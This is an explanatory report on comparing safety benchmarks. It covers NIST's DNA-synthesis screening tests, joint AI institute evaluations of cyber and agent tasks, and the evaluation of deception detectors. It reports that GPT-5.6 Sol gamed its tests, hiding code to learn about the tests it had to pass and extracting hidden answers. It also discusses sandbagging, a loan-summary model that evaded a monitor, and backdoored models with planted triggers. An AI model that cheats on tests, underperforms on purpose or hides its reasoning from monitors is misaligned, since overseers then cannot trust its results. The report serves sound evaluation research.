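NIST labelled each sequence using what biologists already knew about it, then ran the tools to check the labels. The first version, in early 2024, led to a dispute because, according to EBRC, the tools failed to flag many sequences that NIST had labelled as being of concern. These sequences came from regulated organisms, so they met the definition in the US government's framework. The tools' developers regarded them as harmless, following US health department guidance that suggests companies identify sequences in pathogens that should not cause concern.

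NIST rebuilt the set to avoid such cases. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, which contains 999 fragments, each 200 DNA letters long. For the 499 positives, NIST took genes that public databases link to disease and kept fragments that it found only in regulated organisms. The 500 negatives are random fragments from organisms that are neither regulated nor known to cause disease. NIST shuffled the fragments and replaced their names with numbers. Four developers ran their tools on this blinded set, and NIST ran two more.

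Every tool had a sensitivity above 95% and an accuracy above 97%. All six matched NIST's label on 923 of the 999 fragments. Exactly one tool disagreed with the label on another 72, and exactly two disagreed on the remaining 4, so the majority verdict matched the label on all 999.

These results suggest that the tools rarely made the same mistakes on this set. If their disagreements with NIST had been unrelated, two tools would have contradicted the label on about two fragments, which is close to the actual four. Panels of language models do far worse on this measure. However, the overlap is low partly because NIST designed this second version of the set to exclude the kind of sequence that had led the tools to jointly contradict many labels in the first.

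Laird and colleagues trace most of the disagreements to differences in definition or method. For example, the guidance exempts a sequence that also occurs in an unregulated organism, but does not specify whether the match must be in the DNA or in the protein it encodes. Developers also differed over which genes contribute to disease, which databases to search and how long a match has to be. One tool flagged a harmless fragment because it already followed the guidance's stricter recommendation for 2026, to search for shorter matches. The developer lost a point because the scoring treated this as a false alarm.

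These explanations are plausible, but the researchers developed them after unblinding the results, partly in conversations with the developers. Staff from the organisations behind all six tools co-wrote the paper, and a developer has a reason to describe a miss as a difference in definition. The paper gives examples but no full breakdown of the 76 disputed fragments. A stronger test would be to rerun a tool with NIST's database or matching rule and see whether the disagreement disappears.

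The study also includes an earlier version of one tool, from before its developer took part in consensus-building exercises. That version misclassified 138 fragments that none of the six current tools misclassified. It detected most sequences of concern but raised many false alarms, and its accuracy rose to the level of the others after the developer harmonised its database. This was probably a real improvement, because the harmless fragments were labelled by their source organism and not by the other tools' results. For sequences whose correct labels are unsettled, the same change would show only that the tools had become more alike.

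### The monthly test

NIST began monthly testing in August 2025. The tests work like the proficiency tests that laboratories take, except that NIST assigns the labels in advance instead of deriving them from the participants' answers. According to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, each set of 1,000 sequences contains 200 positives, 200 negatives and 600 ungraded sequences. Three partner organisations distribute the sets. A DNA company marks each sequence "flag" or "no flag" and returns its answers for scoring. NIST receives the results without the company's name.

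The participants are now DNA companies instead of software developers, because two companies can use the same tool with different settings. A tool that scored well in NIST's comparison could still perform badly at a company that installed it incorrectly or changed its thresholds.

To pass, a company needs a sensitivity above 95% and an accuracy above 75%. NIST chose these thresholds after seeing the results of the six tools, as levels that all six could already reach. It did not derive them from an estimate of how many missed sequences would be acceptable. The lowest sensitivity among the six was 95.2%, or 24 misses among 499 positives, and one more miss would have put that tool below 95%.

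The accuracy mark is much more lenient. A company that catches all 200 positives can flag 99 of the 200 harmless sequences and still pass, with 301 of 400 answers correct. NIST had a reason to care more about misses, since a false alarm leads only to further checks on the customer. The companies pay for those checks, so they have an incentive to avoid false alarms whatever the pass mark is.

As of July 2026, the median sensitivity was 0.9675 and the median accuracy was 0.9788. These medians do not show how low the weakest results were or how many companies failed. The weakest results matter most here. Gammack warns that one company's failure can undermine the work of all the others. The participants' results are also no guide to how companies that never take the test would perform.

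A single month's result is uncertain too. If a company's true sensitivity were exactly 96.75%, it would miss 6 or 7 of 200 positives on average, but in about one month in eight it would miss 10 or more by chance and fail. Results from several months are therefore more informative than a single pass or failure, if the sets are equally difficult.

### What ungraded items are good for

The 600 ungraded sequences make the test harder to game. Participants cannot tell which 400 are graded, so anyone looking up the answers by hand would have to investigate all 1,000. If specialists at a company checked 50 suspicious sequences, they could expect only about 20 to affect the score.

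Another purpose, according to Laird and colleagues, is to try out sequences that NIST might grade later. Participants' answers can reveal a faulty label or an ambiguous sequence before anyone fails because of it. This is useful whenever the rules change. For example, NIST is preparing a set of sequences of 50 letters instead of 200, and shorter sequences are harder to classify.

Comparing answers on ungraded items can also reveal important differences between companies with equally good scores. Suppose two companies each answer 392 of the 400 graded sequences correctly, an error rate of 2%, but disagree on 120 of the 600 ungraded ones. If each of those 120 has one right answer, then by the d/2 rule at least one company is wrong on at least 10% of the ungraded sequences, so its 2% error rate does not hold for the whole set. If some of the 120 have no right answer because the definition is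 unclear, regulators can still use the disagreement to see where companies treat the same order differently.

NIST's programme page does not include the rate of disagreement on ungraded items, but NIST could publish it without listing the sequences. A government would learn far more about the unsettled cases from that rate than from a more precise median sensitivity.

### Removing the disputed items

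EBRC argues that a pass-or-fail test should contain only sequences that are clearly of concern or clearly harmless, because otherwise a company that failed could dispute the answer key. That is reasonable, but the scores then show only how well a tool handles clear cases. The invented results below compare two tools on 1,000 sequences, 100 of which are disputed when the organisers build the test. Experts later determine the correct labels for all of them.

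| | Correct on the 900 clear sequences | Correct on the 100 disputed sequences | Accuracy on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 882 (98%) | 60 (60%) | 94.2% |
| Tool B | 873 (97%) | 90 (90%) | 96.3% |

A test that leaves out the disputed sequences ranks tool A above tool B, 98% to 97%, even though tool B is more accurate overall and much better where tools tend to disagree. Reviewing only the disputed sequences also distorts the comparison, because it misses the mistakes that the tools share.

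Real disputed sequences may never get correct labels, so the size of this effect in DNA screening is unknown. In the prototype's fungal group, a test restricted to firm labels would leave out more than four fifths of the sequences. Methods could score highly on the remaining sequences and still treat the omitted ones very differently.

NIST continues to remove sequences from its monthly sets when they turn out not to be functionally concerning, and feedback from companies and other organisations shapes later sets. Suppose a company misses 6 of 200 positives and persuades NIST that three of those six are harmless. If NIST replaces them with sequences that the company's software catches, its sensitivity rises from 97% to 98.5% although the software is the same. If the three sequences really were harmless, the removal corrects a fault in the test and the higher figure is more accurate. If the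 company was wrong, the test has lost three items that would have exposed a weakness.

Telling these cases apart requires independent evidence. Experts could decide whether to remove a sequence without knowing which companies had missed it, and NIST could move it into the ungraded part instead of dropping it. Later results would then show whether companies still treat it differently.

### The influence of tool makers

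Developers should be involved because they have spent years studying which sequences matter, and without their objections NIST would probably have kept the faults of its first version. But they also have a stake in the result. Beal, Carter and colleagues (2022) describe one example in *Workshop Report*, an account of the meeting that preceded the prototype. A company may have shipped a sequence after reasonably deciding that it needed no licence. If a shared test set later labels that sequence as controlled, the company could face legal or financial liability, so it would have a reason to argue for a different label regardless of the biology.

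Two of the three organisations that distribute the monthly test, IBBIS and SecureDNA, also produce screening tools. Participants in the EBRC workshops discussed the possible conflict of interest at IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, but did not consider it disqualifying, because its tool is openly available and the test assesses companies, not tools. These reasons address the concern about sales better than the concern about definitions, because an organisation that gives its tool away may still prefer a test that defines dangerous sequences the way its tool does.

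*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to govern it, among the main challenges for screening policy, and also recommends building on NIST's benchmarks. These positions are compatible if people outside the industry also help decide the labels. Wheeler and colleagues wanted to add non-governmental participants to the working group, and the consortium has since also been trying to recruit regulators and pathogen experts.

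### A baseline and its uses

Defenders of the test can reply that nobody claimed it measures performance on difficult cases. Laird and colleagues describe baseline screening as a "minimum acceptable level of performance". EBRC adds that nobody should use the results to rank companies, because a pass means only that a company's screening is minimally sufficient.

This reply is convincing when a company fails the test. If it misses many sequences that NIST and all six tools consider dangerous, a subtle difference in definition is unlikely to be the reason. The company may have installed the software incorrectly or be using an old database, which the test can help it discover. A pass is weaker evidence, because it rules out such basic faults but doesn't show much about how the company handles sequences whose status is unsettled. The test also counts every miss on a graded sequence equally, although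 some of these sequences are far more dangerous than others.

Beal and colleagues had warned that companies might have no incentive to exceed a minimum performance threshold, and that developers might train their tools specifically to pass the test. Monthly sets with hidden graded items make it harder to memorise answers, but they don't give companies a reason to do better than pass.

That matters more under the new US policy, which is due to take full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must run orders through a screener that NIST has verified. NTI reports that NIST will also test screeners and suppliers by simulating attempts to get past them, which could reveal weaknesses that a baseline test does not cover. If certification came to depend mainly on the graded items, companies would have a strong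 commercial reason to agree with NIST on those items but little reason to resolve the rest.

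## Comparing tests of dangerous AI capabilities

NIST can grade a toxin gene as dangerous because biologists already know what the toxin does, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about a new AI model. To learn whether a model could break into a company's computers, someone has to give it computers to attack. The item in such a test is the whole model, and the detector is the procedure: the tasks, the tools the model can use, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Two institutes can follow different procedures and reach different verdicts on the same model. When they do, a verdict that the model has the capability usually deserves more weight than a verdict that it doesn't.

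### Why a success counts for more than a failure

If a model breaks into the test computers by its own work, it has the skill to do so, at least under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack that skill, but the instructions may also have been unclear, a tool may have been broken, or the testers may have stopped too soon. Evaluators call drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) links government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. Its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that weak elicitation can lead them to seriously underestimate a model.

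The number of attempts alone can decide the verdict. If a model succeeds in a share p of attempts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the success rate p is 10%, a tester who makes one attempt has a 10% chance of seeing a success, and a tester who makes ten has a 65% chance of seeing at least one. Even after ten failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 26%. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, so a 10% success rate may be dangerous.

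A success proves that a model has a capability only if the model was unlikely to succeed by luck. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options has a 94% chance of choosing the right answer at least once in ten attempts. Many cyber tests avoid this problem by hiding a string of characters, called a "flag", that the model has to find and is very unlikely to guess.

Suppose three testers report that a model solved 10%, 30% and 60% of the same tasks. The third test shows that the model can solve at least 60% of them, even though the other two results bring the average down to 33%. If the model solved some tasks in the first test that it did not solve in the third, the three tests together show that it can solve more than 60%. Valid results from several testers therefore give a combined lower bound on what the model can do.

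However, the highest result can be too high by chance. If ten testers all measure a true rate of 50% with a standard error of five points, the highest of their results will average nearly 58%. Testers may also have tuned their prompts to the particular tasks. Rerunning the best procedure on fresh tasks corrects for both.

### The institutes' joint exercises

The institutes in NAAIMES have published four exercises in which they tested the same models together.

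| Exercise | Who took part | Held common | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October and November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Model and benchmarks | Prompts, settings and software |
| Second, February 2025 | Led by Singapore, Japan and the UK | Models and translated prompts | Language |
| Third, 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea, UK | Tasks and models | Language; settings of the cyber tests |
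| Bilateral, January 2026 | South Korea, Singapore | Scenarios and models | Software, prompts and handling of turns |

The pilot used Llama-3.1 405B, an open model, and benchmarks with accepted answers. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (since renamed), reports that Singapore first measured an accuracy of 89.9% on school mathematics problems, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. Singapore and the US had used the same worked examples in their prompts. The three teams then shared their code, read the transcripts, and traced the gap to how their programs extracted answers from the model's output and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. The teams had first reached different results even though every problem had a known answer, and the low result was the faulty one.

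The UK, Singapore and US teams deliberately wrote different prompts for a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The UK obtained an F1 of 73.3% and Singapore 77.5%. The US, which had spent more time on its prompt and had the model reason before answering, obtained 82.7%. The average, 77.8%, does not correspond to any procedure the teams used. The US score is the best evidence of what the model can do, while the other two are better evidence of what a user would get with basic instructions.

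The second exercise, introduced in Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), extended the tests to different languages. The third, reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one part, two agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some of the tasks invited fraud or the leaking of private data. Singapore ran all the tests, and the other institutes labelled the results in their own languages.

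Two language models also judged every run. One disagreed with the human labels on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were mostly more lenient than the people, although in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter. Some disagreements came from different definitions of failure. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people counted partial compliance as a failure, while some judges passed the run because the agent had not finished. Other disagreements were plain mistakes, as when a judge recorded that the agent had started the task but still classed the outcome as an "outright refusal".

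The human labels were uncertain because annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the same run was harmful, or whether a task such as sending personal data to a doctor was malicious. The rates at which the judges disagreed with the human labels are therefore not the judges' error rates.

After the second exercise, the institutes switched from one judge to two and kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet, where they might have influenced the annotators. During the third exercise, they rewrote the judges' instructions, which had described only ways to fail.

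### Cyber tests and the causes of failure

The other part of the third exercise measured a capability that could itself be dangerous. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two open models, labelled E and F, 79 flag-finding tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from another benchmark, Cybench. They started from the same settings, with ten attempts per task, and then changed one setting at a time.

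The choice of benchmark mattered most. Model E solved about two thirds of Intercode but only about a tenth of Cybench. Removing a single tool or rewording the prompt had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis. Raising the temperature lowered Model E's success rate and hardly affected Model F's. (The report's closing list of findings attributes the decline to Model F, but the detailed results consistently show it for Model E.)

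Results also varied between attempts at the same task. Of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F solved 45 in some of its ten attempts but not in others, and the same was true of Model E on 39. A tester who allowed only one attempt per task would have recorded many of these tasks as beyond the model's ability.

Testers can sometimes rule out an innocent explanation for failure by experiment, such as a text allowance that is too small. Model E used up its allowance in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling it produced almost no additional successes, so the limit was probably not the main cause of failure. This result applies to Model E on these tasks; a stronger model might make better use of a larger allowance.

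Faults in the test environment are harder to exclude. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of Model E's failed runs and 40% of Model F's. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed another task in all ten attempts, and in one transcript the agent could not download a file that the researchers could open in an ordinary browser. Seah and colleagues believe the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways, but they accept that the success rates may be too low. If several institutes used the same faulty environment, they would all record the same failures, and their agreement would look like strong evidence that the model lacked the skill.

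### Same scenarios, separate set-ups

In January 2026, South Korea and Singapore each built their own test environment. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how both ran three models through 11 office and customer service scenarios, ten times each. A run counted as fully correct if the agent met every condition for completing the task, and as fully safe if it met every applicable condition for handling sensitive data.

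| Model | Fully correct, Singapore | Fully correct, South Korea | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58.7% | 33.6% | 56.9% | 34.5% |
| B | 39.1% | 11.5% | 35.5% | 13.5% |
| C | 8.2% | 0% | 14.4% | 2.9% |

Model A was both fully correct and fully safe in about 39% of Singapore's runs and 8% of South Korea's. The institutes attribute the gap to differences in their set-ups. Both ranked the models in the same order, so a buyer choosing among the three would have made the same choice from either set of results. But someone with only the South Korean results might have concluded that Model C could not complete these tasks, although it succeeded in eight of Singapore's runs.

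The columns on safety can't be combined in the same way, because safe handling of data describes how a model tends to behave. A single bad run is stronger evidence than a good one, since an agent that leaks a password has shown it can do so, while an agent may leak nothing only because it never managed to send the email. The institutes therefore marked a safety condition as not applicable if the agent had not taken the step that could have violated it. For Model C, this removed 26% of the conditions in Singapore and 82% in South Korea. The Canadian team had a similar problem with Farsi in the third exercise, where the agents often failed to operate the translated tools. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

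The institutes had also changed the judge's instructions, giving it 5 to 15 specific yes-or-no conditions for each task, such as whether any email disclosed an API key (a kind of password for software). Reviewers who checked a tenth of the runs disagreed with the judge on 18% of safety verdicts at both institutes, and on 6% and 7% of correctness verdicts. The safety figure is near the bottom of the range from the third exercise, which is encouraging, but the tasks, agents and judge had changed too. The match between the institutes is weak evidence that the rate would hold elsewhere, because both used the same judge. One of the judge's repeated mistakes was to treat an agent's access to sensitive data as a leak.

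NAAIMES now recommends that evaluators always score outputs by the same criteria, but allows them to prompt each model differently when testing what it can do. It also recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. Testers need a shared scoring rule to combine their results as a lower bound, because otherwise the highest score may come from the loosest rule.

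The guidance does not cover tests of agents, although both of the latest exercises used them. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the institutes plan to give agents particular attention in their next round of guidance.

### One model, three time horizons

Even a single tester can get very different results if the scoring rule is not settled. In June, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes this as the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

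Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it was supposed to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same basic set-up.

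| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The result is lowest if cheating counts as failure, highest if it counts as success, and in between if the testers discard the tasks where the model cheated. The flag rates of a detector that refuses to rate some sentences follow the same pattern for the same reason. Discarding tasks assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others. In Sol's case, it also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

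METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. Under the standard rule, the top of the interval is eight times the bottom, while changing the rule multiplies the estimate by at least 24. More runs would narrow the interval but would not resolve how to treat cheating. The 11.3-hour estimate also depends on how well METR recognises cheating. Every undetected case raises it, and every honest solution mistaken for cheating lowers it. METR also says that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have found a different rate.

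If detection were flawless, the lowest value could be a cautious estimate, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR's standard rule therefore makes sense for software work. But the transcripts also show Sol finding and exploiting weaknesses in a system, and someone testing for cyber capabilities could reasonably count some of the same runs as successes.

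The rule may also affect how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer places Sol, at 11.3 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would raise Sol's value far more than the value for a model that rarely cheats, so it could reverse the order.

### From a test result to a threshold

AI companies set capability thresholds above which a model needs stronger safeguards. METR judged that Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It could not base this judgment on the time horizon, so it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The judgment is plausible, but it rests partly on evidence from the model's developer. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's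 post, although METR states that this did not change its conclusions.

A model can cross one company's threshold but not another's, because companies can define thresholds by different effects. In an invented example, a model crosses one company's cyberattack threshold if it can complete an attack on a simulated company without human help. It crosses another company's threshold if it makes unskilled attackers much more successful than they would be with an internet search. A model that completes the simulated attack in three of ten attempts has crossed the first threshold, but that result doesn't show whether it has crossed the second. Finding out requires an uplift study, an experiment in which some people use the model and others don't. A model that never finishes an attack alone might still explain each step well enough to cross the second threshold.

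A company could also base its threshold on reliability and require success in most attempts. Three successes in ten attempts would then show that the capability exists but would not meet the threshold.

### Deciding when a model intends to deceive

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because a company that notices and reports such behaviour would probably notice worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A model could also fail a capability test on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Better prompts and more attempts may not rule out this explanation for a failure.

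A reliable deception detector would help separate these cases. Some proposed detectors examine a model's internal activity, and others ask it follow-up questions, such as whether it has just lied. Comparing them requires examples of deception and honesty with trusted labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not have enough such examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Labeling a response as strategic deception requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

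A false impression can arise without any intent to deceive. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe. In a language model, a reflex and a bluff can be very hard to tell apart. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor missed. It may have been concealing its reasons, or it may have just learned to write more harshly about some applicants.

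Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. Language models usually act as honest assistants, so researchers often put them in fictional scenarios that encourage lying. The model may then be playing a dishonest character as instructed, without trying to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so a model that contradicts what it wrote in another conversation may be honestly reporting a changed belief.

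The ranking of deception detectors can reverse depending on whether the labels count role-play as deception. If they do, a detector that flags only strategic deception seems to miss many cases, and if they count role-play as honest, a detector that flags both seems to raise false alarms.

Researchers can try to work out which explanation is right by changing what the model has reason to believe. For example, they could tell a model that its reader already knows the truth. If it still gives the false answer, habit becomes the more likely explanation. Smith and colleagues recommend such experiments, but each one requires careful study of a single behaviour, so they are a slow way to label a large test set.

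Smith and colleagues also consider easier substitutes, which they conclude are valuable but probably insufficient alone. A detector could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its aim, but someone would still have to establish what the model believes. Labels could also come from the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models but doubt that it will always be enough, and Young's comparison of detectors shows that there is more than one defensible way to judge even whether a trace acknowledges a hint.

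Some measurements are still possible. If a detector flags 1% of transcripts, at most 1% of all transcripts can be false alarms, whatever the correct labels are. A company could use that figure to estimate how many transcripts its staff would have to read. No similar calculation limits how much deception the detector misses, which is the most important number for safety.

### Models with planted behaviour

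Researchers can create known cases by training a model to misbehave under conditions they choose. Such models are often called model organisms, after the animals that biologists breed for experiments. Smith and colleagues mention models that behave badly only when a particular phrase appears, and one that gives wrong answers only if the user's name is Alice. Because the researchers know the behaviour and its trigger, they can hide the trigger from the groups that run the detectors and count how often each detector finds the behaviour.

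Planting a behaviour in a model resembles the way chemists check a laboratory by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample. But a planted behaviour may differ from one that occurs naturally, while the chemists' added substance is the same as the natural one. The researchers know that the model will give Alice a wrong answer, but not that it intends to make her believe something false. Smith and colleagues think a trained response is more likely. They see the same difficulty in fine-tuned models generally, because training a behaviour into a model doesn't make its beliefs and motives any easier to establish.

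A good result on planted cases may therefore not carry over to deception that arises naturally. If a detector recognises all ten planted models in a test, its true detection rate for similar models could still be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level, and the test doesn't measure its rate for models whose deception developed in another way. A poor result is also inconclusive because, as Smith and colleagues point out, a detector that worked perfectly on strategic deception might not react to a reflex.

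Researchers could train a control model with a harmless habit, such as answering in French whenever the user's name is Alice. A detector that flags this habit as well as the wrong answers is probably responding to the trigger or to traces of the extra training. Training the same behaviour into models by several methods would show whether a detector works only on models trained in one way.

Suspicious behaviour from ordinary use would be more representative, but it has no certain labels. Organisers could include it in the ungraded part of a partial reference and grade only the planted cases and their controls.

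## Using the results when the definition is disputed

A company that monitors its model for deception has to act on the flags now, even if researchers take years to agree on what deception is. Platforms with hate speech detectors and DNA companies with disputed sequences are in the same position. Someone with the results of an intercomparison has roughly five options.

| Option | Decisions it suits | Main weakness |
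|---|---|---|
| Adopt one detector and name its definition | Enforcing a written policy, tracking a trend | The result holds only for that definition |
| Report the range over several detectors | Research findings, policy estimates | It gives no verdict on a single item |
| Combine the detectors by vote | Many routine decisions under one agreed definition | The vote hides whose definition won |
| Send disputed items to people | Serious decisions about single items | Nobody sees the errors that detectors share |
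| Settle the definition first | Legal duties and penalties | It is slow and may fail |

### One definition, or several

A platform that removes posts owes its users an explanation, so one detector with a published definition usually serves it best. Users can read the rule and appeal if they think a post does not break it. The platform should also publish the detector's version and threshold. Other people can check the claim that 4.1% of comments scored above 0.7 on a named version, but the claim that 4.1% of comments are hateful depends on a contested concept. ARTMIP's advice to choose a detector by its purpose applies here, as does the warning to choose before seeing results. Rankings should also be published with the detector's name, because changing the detector can reverse them.

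A researcher who wants to know whether hate speech fell after a rule change may not need to choose a definition. Suppose three detectors with different definitions flag these hypothetical shares of comments.

| Definition | Before the change | After the change | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2.0% | 1.6% | 20% |
| Middling | 5.0% | 4.1% | 18% |
| Broad | 9.0% | 7.4% | 18% |

The level after the change is between 1.6% and 7.4%, depending on the definition, but the fall is about a fifth under every definition. The researcher can report the fall with some confidence and give the level as a range. The agreement can still mislead, because all three detectors would have shown the same fall if users had merely replaced slurs with coded words that none of the detectors knew.

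Such a range has no stated probability of containing the truth, though readers may mistake it for a confidence interval. Adding a detector can widen the range but never narrow it, so one bad detector can make the answer look more uncertain than it is. Organisers should name the detector at each end, and exclude a detector only for a fault they can establish without considering how far its result is from the others.

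The range also helps a manager decide whether the definition is worth the time to settle. If the detectors flag between 200 and 260 posts a day and a moderator can read 300, the platform needs one moderator whichever definition it uses. If they flag between 200 and 900, it needs between one and three, so agreeing on a definition could save the salaries of two moderators.

When a verdict carries a legal penalty, someone with authority has to settle the definition first. Otherwise the person who faces the penalty can object that another detector would have cleared them. Officials can use the disputed items to identify what needs settling, sorting them by type and ruling on each type instead of each item. For example, the DNA synthesis consortium planned to ask the US Commerce Department about one such type, genes that many organisms share.

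### What a vote decides

The three detectors from the section on error rates have sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and 0.9 for A, 0.8 and 0.9 for B, and 0.7 and 0.95 for C. We assume for now that they share a definition and make unrelated errors. If the panel flags a comment whenever any detector does, it misses a hateful comment only when all three miss it, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006. It leaves a harmless comment unflagged only when all three do, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.770.

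A majority catches a hateful comment if all three detectors flag it or exactly two do:

0.504 + 0.216 + 0.126 + 0.056 = 0.902

The last two columns below show the expected errors in 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are hateful.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Hateful comments missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 0.994 | 0.770 | 6 | About 2,075 |
| Majority | 0.902 | 0.981 | 98 | 171 |
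| Unanimity | 0.504 | 0.9995 | 496 | 4 or 5 |
| Detector A alone | 0.900 | 0.900 | 100 | 900 |

The best of the three voting rules depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, which users must judge for themselves because the detectors' results don't measure it. Switching from requiring a majority to accepting any single flag prevents 92 misses but adds about 1,900 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 21 times as much harm as a false alarm. Switching from a majority to unanimity is worthwhile only if a miss does less than about 0.4 times as much harm as a false alarm.

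The answer also changes with prevalence. At the 0.29% that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, the two break-even points rise to about 790 and 16. With the same three detectors, someone who considers a miss ten times as harmful as a false alarm should therefore require a majority of them to agree on the collection in the table, but all three to agree on ordinary tweets.

Majority voting helps less when the methods make the same errors. Suppose A and B miss the same 5% of hateful comments, instead of the 2% expected if their errors were independent, and wrongly flag the same 4% of harmless ones instead of 1%, while their individual error rates stay the same. The majority's sensitivity falls to 0.890 and its specificity to 0.954. It misses 110 hateful comments, more than A misses alone, and flags 414 harmless ones. Voting still prevents many false alarms, but a third fewer than it would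 with independent errors. The correlated errors Kohli measured in language models suggest that a panel of AI judges would lose more of the benefit than this.

Sending disputed comments to human reviewers works better than any of the three votes, if the platform has enough reviewers to read them. With unrelated errors, the detectors disagree on about 2,560 of the 10,000 comments. If the reviewers always judge correctly, only about 10 errors remain, all on comments where the detectors agreed. With the shared errors, the detectors disagree on fewer comments, about 2,260, but about 33 errors remain. A fall in disputes can therefore mean that the detectors are making more of the same mistakes. The reviewers also need a written definition, because without one each will apply a personal rule and they will disagree as the detectors did.

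These calculations do not work if the detectors use different definitions. Suppose three detectors each apply their own definition of hate speech without error. The strict one flags threats against protected groups, the middle one also flags insults against those groups, and the broad one flags any insult or threat. Labeling a comment as hate speech when any detector flags it gives the same results as the broad definition, a majority vote gives the same results as the middle one, and requiring unanimity gives the same results as the strict one. If two more companies submit copies of the strict detector, the majority vote switches to the strict definition, even though nobody has made a new argument about what counts as hate speech.

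A majority vote among detectors can also produce a definition that none of their builders chose. If one detector flags slurs, another flags threats and another flags any attack on a religion, the vote flags comments with at least two of these features. A user who asks why a post was removed would learn only how many detectors flagged it.

### Comparing flag rates between systems

Researchers often use one detector to compare several AI systems, for example by reporting how often a jailbreak succeeds against each. Using the same detector throughout looks fair, but by the flag-rate formula from the first section, the reported rate also depends on how well the detector reads each system's responses:

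reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 10% of the time against each of two systems, and the detector recognises 90% of the successes against both. It wrongly flags 2% of the first system's safe responses and 8% of the second's. The first system's reported success rate is 0.09 + 0.018 = 10.8%, and the second's is 0.09 + 0.072 = 16.2%. The second system appears 50% more vulnerable, although the jailbreak succeeds equally often against both.

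A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still report different rates for them when their true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the true rate is 50% for both systems and the judge is right on 80% of each system's responses, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. A researcher who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would miss these differences.

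Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's characteristic safe response for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Judges' error rates can also vary between attack methods. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to a request, which may make a model produce confused text that a judge counts as a success.

If researchers know the error rates for each system, they can recover the true rate:

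true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For the second system above, this gives (0.162 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08) = 10%. Using the first system's error rates by mistake would give 16%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers measure and publish the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method. This is hard because measuring error rates requires correct labels, and correct labels require a definition. For this reason, they recommend settling the definition before choosing a judge or calculating rates.

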